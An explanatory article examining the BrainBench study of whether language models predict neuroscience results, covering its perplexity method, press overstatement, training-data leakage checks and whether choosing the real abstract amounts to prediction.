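# Criticism of the BrainBench study: memorization, plausibility and what counts as prediction

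## What did the BrainBench study claim, and how was the claim received?

BrainBench is a test made of pairs of neuroscience abstracts. In each pair, one is the published abstract of a real study and the other is a copy with altered results, and the test-taker has to pick the real one. Xiaoliang (Ken) Luo and Bradley Love of University College London (UCL) built it with 37 co-authors to find out whether large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could predict the results of experiments. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint in March 2024. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, online on 27 November 2024. The models beat the neuroscientists who took the test by a wide margin. The data and code are public, so anyone can recheck the scores. Most of the argument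 about the study is over a question that is harder to settle, which is whether picking the real abstract counts as predicting a result.

### How the test works

BrainBench is built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 in five sections, ranging from cellular and molecular neuroscience to behaviour and cognition. For 200 of the pairs, neuroscientists among the co-authors made the altered copy by hand. They left the background and methods alone and changed the results only enough to overturn the basic finding. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases". One edit often requires several more, because a later sentence that still mentions the decrease would reveal the original result.

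Another 100 pairs came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which followed long written instructions that Luo and colleagues print in full. In one worked example, a study found enhanced long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons) and deficits in long-term depression (a lasting weakening). In the altered copy, the potentiation is impaired and the depression enhanced. The instructions called for an abstract that was "empirically wrong, but not logically incoherent". They end with a list of mistakes from GPT-4's earlier attempts: edits that contradicted the study's conclusion, edits to trivial findings, and edits to the opening sentence. A reader can spot a copy that contradicts itself without knowing any neuroscience, so the test depends heavily on the quality control that human experts and GPT-4 then applied to every pair. Eight of GPT-4's hundred altered copies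 matched a human-made one word for word.

People took the test by reading both versions and clicking on one. The models took it differently. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given any passage, it assigns a probability to each token in light of the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number for how surprising the passage is to the model. For an abstract $X$ made of tokens $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_t$, and a model with parameters $\theta$,

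$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right\}$$

Here $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula takes the logarithm of each such probability, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and exponentiates. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score a perplexity of 1, the minimum, and less predictable text scores higher. The decision rule is then a comparison of two numbers:

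$$X_{\text{chosen}} = \begin{cases} X_{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}}) < \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}}) \\ X_{\text{alt}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the paper's illustration, an original abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and an altered version has 2.173. The model counts as choosing the abstract with the lower perplexity, so its answer here is correct. The reciprocal of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.69 for the original and about 0.46 for the altered version. These figures are only for a diagram, and real abstracts are less predictable. The paper's plot of one model's perplexities has an axis marked at 5, 10 and 15.

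Each model received one abstract at a time, after a line that began "You are a neuroscientist with deep knowledge in neuroscience". A script then compared the two abstracts' perplexities, so no model answered a question about neuroscience. Luo and colleagues preferred this to asking for an answer in conversation, which they regard as less reliable. The method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and they tested only models whose weights anyone can download.

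A model of this kind scores each word using only the words before it. The two abstracts are identical up to the first altered word, so everything before that word adds the same amount to both sums. The difference comes from the altered words and the words after them, which the model scores in light of the preceding background and methods. If a model has learned which results tend to go with which methods, that would affect the difference, but so would any other feature that makes the edited wording less likely than the original.

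### What the models scored

Luo and colleagues tested 15 models from four families: Galactica, which Meta had designed for scientific text, and the general-purpose Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy. The 171 neuroscientists, who each judged a handful of pairs online, averaged 63.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average, and the models' average was higher than the humans' in all five subfields. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when the study counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. The pairs made by GPT-4 gave similar results.

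Surprisingly, models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as models ten or more times larger. Versions tuned for conversation did slightly worse than their untuned counterparts. The models tended to agree with one another about which pairs were hard (an average rank correlation of 0.75) but hardly agreed with the humans (0.15). Luo and colleagues consider the low correlation promising for teams of people and models, since the two would make different mistakes. The correlation could also be low because the models were responding to something in the text that neuroscientists do not use when they judge a finding, and it is not enough on its own to determine which interpretation is right.

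The authors then tried to improve one of the models, Mistral-7B, by training it further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience writing from 2002 to 2022, about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added weights, in this case equal to about 8% of the model's size. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 86%, compared with 83% for Mistral-7B.

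On 200 pairs, that is a gain of six pairs. Luo and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their test compares only the perplexity of the *correct* abstracts before and after the extra training, and leaves out the altered copies. That perplexity changed a great deal, as one would expect of any model trained on that much neuroscience prose. The sampling error on a single score of 83% from 200 pairs is about 2.7 points. A pair-by-pair comparison of the two models would be more sensitive and might well confirm the gain, but the current evidence that neuroscience training helped on the task itself is thin.

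The calibration result is more robust. The authors measured a model's confidence as the absolute difference between the two perplexities (0.714 in the example above). They ranked each model's 200 pairs by confidence, split the ranking into 20 equal bins and computed the accuracy in each. Accuracy rose with confidence for all 15 models, as it did for the human experts, who had rated their own confidence on a slider. In weather forecasting, "calibrated" usually means that it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A difference in perplexity is not a probability, so BrainBench can only support a looser sense of the word, in which more confident answers are more often right.

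### What the authors said it meant

Luo and colleagues had already set out the interpretation in the preprint. They describe most tests of scientific ability in language models as backward-looking because the tests require recall of settled facts, such as the year of the Gettysburg Address. A forward-looking test, such as BrainBench, requires predicting an outcome that is still open, as when a table tennis fan predicts the next round from what she knows of the players. Language models tend to blend half-remembered sources into something new, which is called hallucination when the task is to recall a fact. Luo and colleagues consider this tendency useful when the task is to look ahead, and there they call it generalization or prediction.

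Like the title, the abstract of the published article describes the models as surpassing experts "in predicting experimental outcomes". Elsewhere, the article describes the task more literally, as selecting which of two versions contains the actual results. It presents showing that models "can identify likely results" as a first step, to be followed by systems that generate possible results and weigh them.

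The headline numbers stayed the same between the March preprint and the November journal version, but some of the wording became more careful. In the preprint, the authors wrote that language models "uncover the underlying patterns or structure of a domain" and compared them to scientists who build intuitions over years of reading. In the corresponding passage of the journal version, they dropped the comparison and wrote that the models "can potentially generalize to novel situations". They also added another check against memorization, using a small model they had trained from scratch.

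### The press release and the coverage

UCL's press release went further than the paper. The version Neuroscience News reprinted, *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, opens by stating that language models can predict the results of "proposed neuroscience studies" better than human experts. But every study in BrainBench had been completed and published before it was used to make a test pair.

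Press coverage repeated the word "proposed". The news agency ANI kept it in the copy that ThePrint ran as *Nuroscience study results can be better predicted by AI than human experts*, but changed "predict" to "anticipate" and "accurately" to "correctly". Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* (2024) uses it in the first sentence, although it later explains the pairs of abstracts correctly. Lab News' *LLMs’ neuroscience predictions leave the experts trailing* describes the models as working on "neuroscience study proposals" in competition with "leading academics in the field", which overstates the group's seniority, since 51 of the 171 were doctoral students.

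The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* departs furthest from the study. It describes the models and the experts as predicting "whether scientific hypotheses would be supported by experimental data". That would require a stated hypothesis for each study and a yes-or-no verdict on it. BrainBench needs neither, because both abstracts in a pair report a finding, and the real one may or may not be what the researchers had hoped for. The headline of a Substack newsletter, *LLMs surpass humans in predicting which neuroscience experiments will succeed*, misdescribes the test in much the same way. A reader who believed either version would think that a laboratory could show a model its plans and learn whether they would work out. Luo hopes to build such a tool, but BrainBench did not test one.

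The Decoder also wrongly described the experts with the highest self-rated expertise as the "highest-performing" ones. The two groups are different, and BrainBench reports a figure only for the experts who rated themselves highest.

eWeek's *BrainBench* (2024) puts the AI ahead "by 23%" in its headline, but the averages in the article differ by 18 points. The 23 probably comes from subtracting the experts' 63% from BrainGPT's 86%, which compares the best model with the average human. In *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (2025), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Kara-Yakoubian says the researchers "ensured" that the test items were absent from the models' training data. Luo and colleagues had reported only that they found "no indication" of memorization, which is a weaker claim and the one their checks can support. Kara-Yakoubian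 adds that confidence tracked correctness better in the models than in the humans, but the main text of Luo and colleagues' paper reports a positive relation for both and does not rank them.

None of the four fuller accounts, in Times Higher Education, The Decoder, eWeek and PsyPost, quotes a scientist from outside the project. The first three quote only Luo and Love, and Kara-Yakoubian's PsyPost article quotes nobody. The most repeated quotation was Love's remark that the models' success suggests "a great deal of science is not truly novel" (The Decoder attributed it to Luo). The remark offers a less impressive explanation of his own result, that the models may do well because published findings tend to resemble earlier ones.

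Love has since restated the claim at full strength, writing in The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI* of a "superhuman ability to predict experimental outcomes". He gives the example of Michael Schwarzschild, a Harvard neurologist who found a possible biomarker for Parkinson's disease and later learned that studies from the 1980s and 1990s had hinted at it. When Love's team tested its models on the finding, they rated the true result the most likely. This evidence is a single case whose answer was known before the test, but it illustrates the authors' hope for a model that connects old hints researchers have forgotten.

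### Who has criticized it in public

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* has 90 citations, according to the University of Bristol's record, but hardly anyone has criticized it under their own name. There appears to be no formal comment on it in a journal, no post-publication review and no sustained critique by a named scientist. *Nature Human Behaviour* thanks three referees, Andrew Lampinen, Patrick Mineault and Max Pellert. Their reports do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what they objected to or whether they prompted the more careful wording of the final version.

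The remaining responses are informal or indirect. An anonymous forum post, *I feel like this says more about neuroscience than it does about LLMs*, is a joke and has no value as evidence, though its point is close to Love's own about unoriginal science. *SciPredict* is a more substantial challenge. In this later study, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, giving models the set-up of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asking them to predict the results. The models got between 14% and 26% right and human experts about 20%, and the models' stated confidence was almost no guide to their accuracy.

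Sehwag and colleagues call SciPredict the first benchmark for predicting experimental outcomes in the natural sciences. BrainBench, public since its preprint of March 2024, is about two years older and largely about biology, so the claim makes sense only if BrainBench belongs to another field or measures something else. This is at most an implied criticism. The two benchmarks' percentages are not directly comparable, since many SciPredict questions offer no answer options, and SciPredict took confidence from the models' written output while BrainBench derived it from perplexities.

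The most explicit statement of any objection is in the original paper. Luo and colleagues write that if the models had memorized the published abstracts during training, "they would naturally assign lower perplexity scores to the correct abstracts", and the test would reward memorization.

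## Could the models have seen the answers in training?

All the abstracts in BrainBench appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, and the training data for most of the models ended before then. In their supplement, Luo and colleagues give training cutoffs (the date after which no text entered a model's training data) of July 2022 for Galactica, September 2022 for Llama 2 and December 2022 for Falcon. The training data for these three families therefore almost certainly did not include the journal's versions of the abstracts.

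The training data may have included earlier versions of the test papers. Neuroscientists often post a manuscript on a preprint server such as bioRxiv months before a journal publishes it, and the preprint's abstract usually reports the same results in similar words. Findings also circulate in theses and conference abstracts. A model trained on such a text could pick the right abstract without predicting anything, a problem researchers call leakage.

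Prior exposure is harder to rule out for Mistral-7B. Luo and colleagues list its training cutoff as unknown, and it came out in September 2023, after the journal had published more than half of that year's abstracts. Mistral-7B may have trained on some of those published abstracts, and BrainGPT would then have inherited the advantage.

The researchers asked human participants whether they recognised an abstract, and dropped the trials in which they did. There was no equivalent check for the models, so the researchers looked for leakage indirectly.

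### The zlib–perplexity ratio

Their main check compares how well a model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. For a text $X$, Luo and colleagues computed

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{ZLIB}(X)}{\mathrm{PPL}(X)}$$

The numerator is the size of the text after compression with zlib, which shortens text by replacing repeated strings. Zlib has no training data, so its output depends only on the text. The denominator is the model's perplexity. If zlib can hardly shrink a text but the model predicts it easily, the ratio is high and the model has probably memorized the text.

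The authors applied the ratio to the largest Falcon, Llama 2 and Galactica models, since large models memorize the most. For comparison, they used texts from RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages in Falcon's training data. For Llama 2, they used arXiv papers from the second half of 2021, which were probably in its training data, and from the second half of 2023, which were not. For Galactica, they used the same two sets plus bioRxiv papers from the same periods. They also used the Gettysburg Address as a reference point for all three models, because its old-fashioned English should compress poorly and copies of it are widespread on the web.

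The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorization, but the papers did not, whether or not they had been in the training data. Results for the two groups of papers overlapped heavily, and the BrainBench abstracts fell in the same range. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store scientific papers as "general patterns, similar to human schemas", because a paper probably occurs only once in the training data.

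A critic can argue that if the ratio is the same for papers inside and outside the training data, it cannot show which group the BrainBench abstracts belong to. The Falcon comparison is weaker still, because it includes no text known to be outside the training data to compare with the BrainBench abstracts.

### What the ratio can detect

Later work has largely settled whether the ratio can detect a text that occurred once in the training data. Telling whether a text was in a model's training data is called membership inference. Researchers usually score a method by its AUC, the probability that the method rates a random training text as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

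*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on models whose training data is public. One method closely resembles the ratio but uses the logarithm of perplexity. Its AUC on biomedical papers from PubMed Central was between 0.500 and 0.506 for every model size up to 12 billion parameters. On arXiv papers it never exceeded 0.521. Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the size of the training data, which developers typically train on only about once, and to the amount of wording that papers share. On average, 41% of the seven-token sequences in the unseen PubMed Central papers also occurred somewhere in the training data.

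They also found that these methods can seem to work just because the outside texts are newer and so differ in vocabulary and subject. Luo and colleagues' comparison papers were two years apart, which should have made the groups easier to separate, but the ratio still failed to do so.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models from scratch after inserting chosen texts a known number of times, assigned at random. These are the AUCs of the zlib measure for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens:

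| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The zlib measure works very well on a text with dozens of copies in the training data, which explains the result for the Gettysburg Address. It hardly works at all on a text with only one copy, and a leaked preprint would be much closer to that.

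A text can also leave a faint trace in a model even when a test fails to detect it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a method that takes far more computation, comparing a model with 128 others trained on different samples of the same data. On models that had gone through their training data only once, it reached AUCs from about 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the model.

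A model could also have trained on a preprint without the standard methods detecting it, because authors often revise an abstract before publication. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text, these methods confidently classified it as unseen.

A more sensitive check was available in principle. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference does work on large models when it pools evidence from many documents. *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that compressibility is a reliable guide to memorization for sets of texts, but not for single ones. One could divide the 200 BrainBench abstracts into those that had preprints and those that did not, and compare the two sets.

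### How much one copy would help

The critic is right about the ratio, but that does not mean leakage inflated the scores. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, distinguishes whether a model was exposed to a test item from how much the exposure changed its score. The evidence on the second question is more favorable to Luo and colleagues.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Four copies of a question raised a 774-million-parameter model's accuracy on such questions by about 15 percentage points. They estimated the effect of one copy at no more than about 3 points. Wei and colleagues found that, in models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on some tests.

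Wei and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles BrainBench. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, added one of each pair to the training data, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The added sentence tended to get the higher probability only when the training data contained at least four copies of it. Abstracts are longer than sentences, and BrainBench's altered abstracts also differ from the originals in meaning, so fewer copies could be enough to produce the effect there. Rewording the abstracts would not necessarily remove it. Singh trained models on the answers to invented programming tasks, repeating each record 32 times, and accuracy rose by 3 to 11 points. Most of that gain remained when he paraphrased the tasks.

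Models also forget what they saw earlier in training. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of even 144 copies disappeared in a small model after further training on clean text. This further training used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, a well-known rule of thumb. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which contamination also faded, but the effect of 144 copies was still measurable after the same amount of further training.

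How far this applies to BrainBench depends on the model. Llama 2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which is about 14 times the Chinchilla ratio for the 7-billion-parameter version but only 1.4 times for the 70-billion version. The smaller model therefore had much more opportunity to forget. Bordt and colleagues and Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize more from the same number of copies. If leakage had driven the BrainBench scores, the largest models should have scored well above the smallest, but they did not. The similar scores are better evidence against leakage than the ratio is, though Luo and colleagues do not use them to argue this.

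### Publication date against difficulty

Luo and colleagues also checked whether leaked preprints had helped the models. A paper published in January 2023 is more likely to have had a preprint before the cutoff than one published in October, so if leaked preprints helped, the early pairs should be easier. They measured how easy a pair was by the difference between its two perplexities and correlated this with the publication date. Leakage would produce a negative correlation, but none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero. They were 0.003 for Falcon-180B (p = 0.97), −0.032 for Llama-2-70B (p = 0.65) and 0.033 for Galactica-120B (p = 0.65).

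Publication date is a poor guide to whether a preprint existed. Some authors never post one, and others post one more than a year before publication. To be in Llama 2's training data, a preprint of a January paper had to be at least four months old at publication, and a preprint of a December paper at least about fifteen months old. The chance of leakage would fall over the year, but perhaps only slightly.

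Suppose that preprints of 30% of the January abstracts and 10% of the December ones had leaked, with a steady decline in between. A fifth of the test would be compromised, yet the correlation between date and leakage would be only about −0.14. The correlation between date and difficulty would be even weaker, because many other things affect how hard a pair is. With 200 pairs, chance regularly produces correlations as large as 0.14 in either direction. The check would probably have missed this decline, though it could have detected a steeper one.

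The correlation would have been much more informative for Mistral. That model came out in September 2023, so its training data could have included the journal's abstracts from early that year but not those from October onwards. Luo and colleagues report the correlation only for the other three families. It would also be fairly simple to check directly by looking up each of the 200 papers on the preprint servers and comparing the models' accuracy on papers with and without a preprint dated before the cutoff. Luo and colleagues report no such comparison in the paper or its supplement.

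### Models trained from scratch

The strongest check is to train a model on texts that exclude the answers, so there is no need to detect whether it has seen them. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models, a design OpenAI published in 2019, from random weights on texts they had collected themselves. These were the same neuroscience texts used to train BrainGPT. They ran only to 2022 and included no preprints or BrainBench items.

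The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the human experts' 63.4%. It used a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) built for neuroscience, which keeps more technical terms whole. Training from scratch worked less well with GPT-2's standard tokenizer. The team also took OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2, which predates all the BrainBench studies, and trained it further on the neuroscience texts. That model scored 63.5%. The largest model they trained from scratch, with 774 million parameters, scored 72%.

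The authors chose the training data, so nobody has to infer from perplexities what was in it. An article from 2022 could still reveal an answer by citing a preprint and stating its main finding, and the collection included full articles as well as abstracts. Such passing mentions probably don't account for much of the 72%.

In the main paper, Luo and colleagues describe the result as "superhuman performance". That is fair for the 774-million-parameter model, whose lead over the experts is about two and a half times its standard error, but the smallest model only matched them. A model can therefore beat the experts without leaked abstracts. The 72% score is 8.6 points above the experts' score, which is a little under half of the 18-point gap between the experts and the average of the 15 large models. Leaked abstracts may or may not have helped the large models gain the other 9.4 points.

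Model size is the obvious alternative explanation. The clean models improved by 9 points between 124 million and 774 million parameters, and the smallest of the 15 large models has roughly nine times as many parameters as the largest clean one. Two further scores in the supplement fit this explanation. TinyLlama, a general-purpose model with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 70.5%, slightly below the clean 774-million-parameter model, so its broader training data gave it no visible advantage. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, came out in April 2024, after the journal had published every abstract in the test. It scored 82.5%, hardly more than models with 2022 cutoffs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of exposure to the abstracts, because the models differ in much more than that. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on texts known to be free of leakage would be a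 far better test, but an expensive one.

### How much leakage would it take?

A simple calculation, which is not in any of these papers, puts a bound on the problem. Suppose that a model always answers leaked pairs correctly and answers the rest at some clean rate $c$. To reach an overall accuracy $A$, the share of leaked pairs $L$ must be

$$L = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

If $A$ is the models' average of 81.4% and $c$ is the human rate of 63.4%, the leaked share is 0.180/0.366, or about 49%. Leakage could explain the models' whole lead over the experts only if about 98 of the 200 pairs had leaked. The human rate is too low a baseline, though, because a model without leaked abstracts has reached 72%. Setting $c$ to 72% lowers the share to 0.094/0.280, or about 34%, which is about 67 pairs.

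Both figures are minimums because the calculation assumes that one leaked text guarantees a correct answer. If a leaked preprint raised accuracy by only 3 points, as Bordt and colleagues' estimate for a single copy suggests, leaking all 200 abstracts would raise the score by 3 points. Their models were much smaller than Llama-2-70B or Falcon-180B, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, leakage alone is unlikely to explain the lead over the experts. It could account for a few points of that lead, and none of the study's checks rules this out.

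### Why newer models cannot simply retake the test

Models have improved a lot since 2024, but BrainBench scores for the latest ones would be hard to interpret. The abstracts have been in print since 2023 under a licence that lets anyone copy them, and the test pairs have been on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have had several copies of an original abstract in its training data, from the journal's site, PubMed and the test files. The altered version would have come only from the test files, if it was included at all. That imbalance favours the correct answer, and several copies are enough to matter in the experiments above.

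Test material does end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes four recent models that sometimes answered a question from a public test and then wrote out other questions from it. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, with their solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and 0%. BrainBench was not among the 20 tests in the study, so it is unknown whether current models were trained on it.

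Luo and colleagues recommended in 2024 that benchmarks "should routinely be refreshed". A fair test of a current model would need new pairs, made from studies with no preprint or other public version before that model's training cutoff.

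## Is picking the real abstract the same as predicting a result?

Predicting a result means saying how an experiment will come out before anyone knows. In BrainBench, the model reads the actual result in an abstract that researchers wrote after seeing their data, alongside a version with a false result. It could pick the right version without doing what a scientist would call forecasting, even if the study wasn't in its training data.

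A model might choose the real abstract because it reads more like the rest of the literature. It might also pick up hints in the background sentences, which the authors chose and worded knowing the results, or detect the editing, since only one version was altered. The test's design invites all three objections. Luo and colleagues ran several relevant analyses, which are much stronger evidence against the first objection than against the other two.

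### What goes into the perplexity gap

A little algebra, which is not in the paper, shows what each analysis can establish. Let $C$ stand for the unchanged background and methods, $R_o$ for the original results and $R_a$ for the altered ones. If both versions have the same number of tokens, the one with the lower perplexity is the one whose results the model finds more probable given $C$. Bayes' theorem splits that comparison in two:

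$$\log\frac{p(R_o\mid C)}{p(R_a\mid C)} = \log\frac{p(R_o)}{p(R_a)} + \log\frac{p(C\mid R_o)}{p(C\mid R_a)}$$

The term $p(R_o)/p(R_a)$ measures how much more common the original wording is in general. If neuroscientists report increases more often than decreases, this term favours an increase whatever the experiment. The term $p(C\mid R_o)/p(C\mid R_a)$ measures how much better the original results fit the study's background and method.

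Real knowledge of neuroscience improves the fit, but so do hints in the background, because an author who has found an increase tends to write a background that leads up to one. Traces of editing can affect either term, because clumsy wording makes the altered results less probable in general and a leftover contradiction makes them fit badly.

### Taking the context away

Luo and colleagues tested whether the models needed the rest of the abstract. They gave the models only single sentences that contained an altered result, and averaged the accuracy over those sentences in each abstract. Performance dropped sharply, which Luo and colleagues call "strong evidence" that the models combine information from across the abstract, including the background and methods. A model that relied only on the more common wording should have done about as well without the context.

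Some of the drop would have happened even if the models made no use of the background and methods, because an abstract often has several altered sentences and the test judges each one alone. If an abstract had four, each of which would lead a model to the right answer 65% of the time, and their clues were independent and normally distributed, adding the clues together would give 78% accuracy without any background or methods. Real edits often repeat the same reversal, so the true gain would be smaller. A cleaner test would keep all the results sentences and delete only the background and methods, but the paper reports no such test.

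In a further test, the BrainBench study moved sentences between abstracts from the same subfield, so that findings appeared among sentences from unrelated studies. Accuracy fell again, though less than when the models had no context. Any text from the same subfield therefore helps a little, and the rest of the benefit of context depends on the study's own sentences.

Together, the two tests make it unlikely that the models merely choose the more common wording. But the tests cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of hints, because deleting or replacing a study's background removes both.

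### The first altered word

The supplement also tracks how the difference in perplexity builds up through each pair of abstracts. The analysis covers one model, apparently Mistral-7B, and compares its preference at the first alteration with its preference at the end:

| Preference at the first alteration, then at the end | Measured at the first altered token | Measured at the first altered sentence |
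|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 63% | 71% |
| Wrong, then right | 20% | 12% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 9% | 14% |

Luo and colleagues point to the 20% of pairs in which the model favored the wrong abstract at first and the right one by the end. In these pairs, one odd word did not decide the choice. But the text after the first alteration contains more alterations as well as more science. In one of their examples, the model starts wrong and recovers over six edits, most of which swap words such as "low" and "high". In another, it starts right, goes wrong about halfway through, and recovers only at the last edit, where "hypo" becomes "hyper". A careless edit could also produce a late recovery, because the contradiction would appear only at a sentence the editor had forgotten to change.

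At the first altered token, the model already preferred the right version in 71% of pairs (the sum of two rows in the table), before it had read the rest of the results or the conclusion. This is the closest the study comes to testing a forecast, because the model has to judge what comes next from the preceding text alone. At that point it is about eight percentage points more accurate than the neuroscientists, who saw both abstracts in full. However, the preceding text may contain hints, and the altered word may be an unnatural one.

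### Traces of the editing

The instructions to GPT-4 show how easily the surrounding text can reveal an edit. They require that changes not be "identifiable or decodable from the rest of the abstract", and that an editor who replaces "decline" with "enhancement" also change "a" to "an". About half of the eleven entries in the list of GPT-4's earlier mistakes concern inconsistency. GPT-4 had made edits that contradicted all its other edits or didn't fit the start of their own sentence, and it had only partly updated some conclusions. It had also changed verbs that a reader could follow without understanding any of the science.

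The quality control on the final pairs could catch a contradiction, but wording that is only slightly less natural than the original is harder to catch. Perplexity is sensitive to such differences.

The experts who edited abstracts by hand had the same criteria but did not always follow them. The rules forbid changes to the methods, yet in one pair from the supplement the versions differ in the words "chemogenetic" and "electrophysiological", which both describe kinds of laboratory technique. Another edit in that pair swaps "palatability" and "diversity". The model got the pair right from the first altered word to the last, and the perplexity gap grew several times larger than in the other two worked examples.

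The models beat the neuroscientists on both sets of pairs, so their lead does not depend on the habits of one kind of editor. The lead was much smaller on GPT-4's pairs (95% confidence interval 8 to 13 points) than on the expert-made pairs (17 to 20 points). GPT-4's pairs were either easier for the people or harder for the models, and the lead alone is not enough to tell which.

Wording alone might shift perplexity enough to affect BrainBench results. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) reports that replacing words in abstracts with synonyms moved perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. The researchers take this as evidence that perplexity reflects scientific meaning more than phrasing. That is reassuring for comparisons between whole papers, but BrainBench depends on much smaller differences. The effect size that Luo and colleagues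 report for BrainGPT implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 among the original abstracts. Half of that is nearly 1, which is larger than the gap in any of their three worked examples. The comparison is rough, since a BrainBench editor changes only a few words.

A direct check would be fairly easy. Editors could reword the original abstracts without changing the findings, and researchers could test whether the models still preferred the untouched text. If the models did, some of the BrainBench score would come from the editing. Luo and colleagues report no such control.

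### Hints in the background

Scientists usually decide what goes into the background of an abstract after they finish the analysis, including which earlier finding to mention, which brain region to introduce and which of their measurements to describe. An abstract that opens with what researchers have long assumed often goes on to report a result that contradicts it, and a reader can learn to expect this without knowing anything about the brain.

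The GPT-4 instructions warn about a form of this selection. A brain-imaging abstract on learning might mention the hippocampus but leave out the striatum, which was also active, "because it was not the focus of the study". The warning is meant to prevent altered results that might be true. But this selection also means that the regions an abstract mentions early are a clue to the regions that mattered in the end.

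None of the study's analyses can measure how much such clues help. The token-level analysis leaves the clues in place, and the context tests remove them together with legitimate information about the experiment. The best remedy would be backgrounds that scientists wrote before they had results. Registered reports would be a natural source, because journals accept the introduction and methods of these articles before data collection.

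### Models that read the results first

A later experiment by some of the BrainBench researchers helps explain how a model can solve the task. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience literature with every character in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. The backward models scored slightly higher than models trained on normal text, though the difference was not significant. The largest backward model also beat the human experts.

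The three researchers concluded that language models are general learners of patterns and poor models of how people process language. They also found that the backward models agreed less with humans about which pairs were hard. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, later identified errors in this set-up, including a missing marker at the start of each text and a separate tokenizer for reversed text. They trained 27 new models, 18 of which they could test on BrainBench. Forward and backward models again performed similarly, with no backward advantage, but their correlations with human difficulty were now almost the same, at 0.12 and 0.10.

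The 2025 paper also proves that the similarity is what probability theory would lead one to expect. A text has one overall probability, and multiplying the word-by-word probabilities gives the same total in either direction:

$$p(C)\,p(R\mid C) = p(R)\,p(C\mid R)$$

A forward model reads the methods before it scores the results. A backward model reads the conclusion and results first, then uses them to score the methods and background. It never predicts a result from a method in the ordinary sense, yet it does just as well on BrainBench. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model can judge whether the parts of a finished abstract fit together.

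The models may still be able to forecast. By the same equation, a model with accurate probabilities for whole abstracts would also have accurate probabilities for results given methods. The experiment only removes one reason to think that a high score must come from forecasting.

### Is reading patterns enough?

Luo and colleagues would accept much of this. They built BrainBench to find out whether models had learned "the fundamental patterning of methods and results" in neuroscience, so a finding that models rely on patterns does not count against the study. They suspect that prediction in the field depends on many weak, interrelated signals and very little on step-by-step deduction. Love's remark that a great deal of science "is not truly novel" supports this view, because someone who knows the earlier results well will then usually know what to expect.

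This is a good answer to the complaint about typicality. Weather forecasters and doctors also reason from what usually happened in similar cases, and we still call their conclusions predictions. If studies with a given method typically find a certain result, it is sensible to predict that result for a new study.

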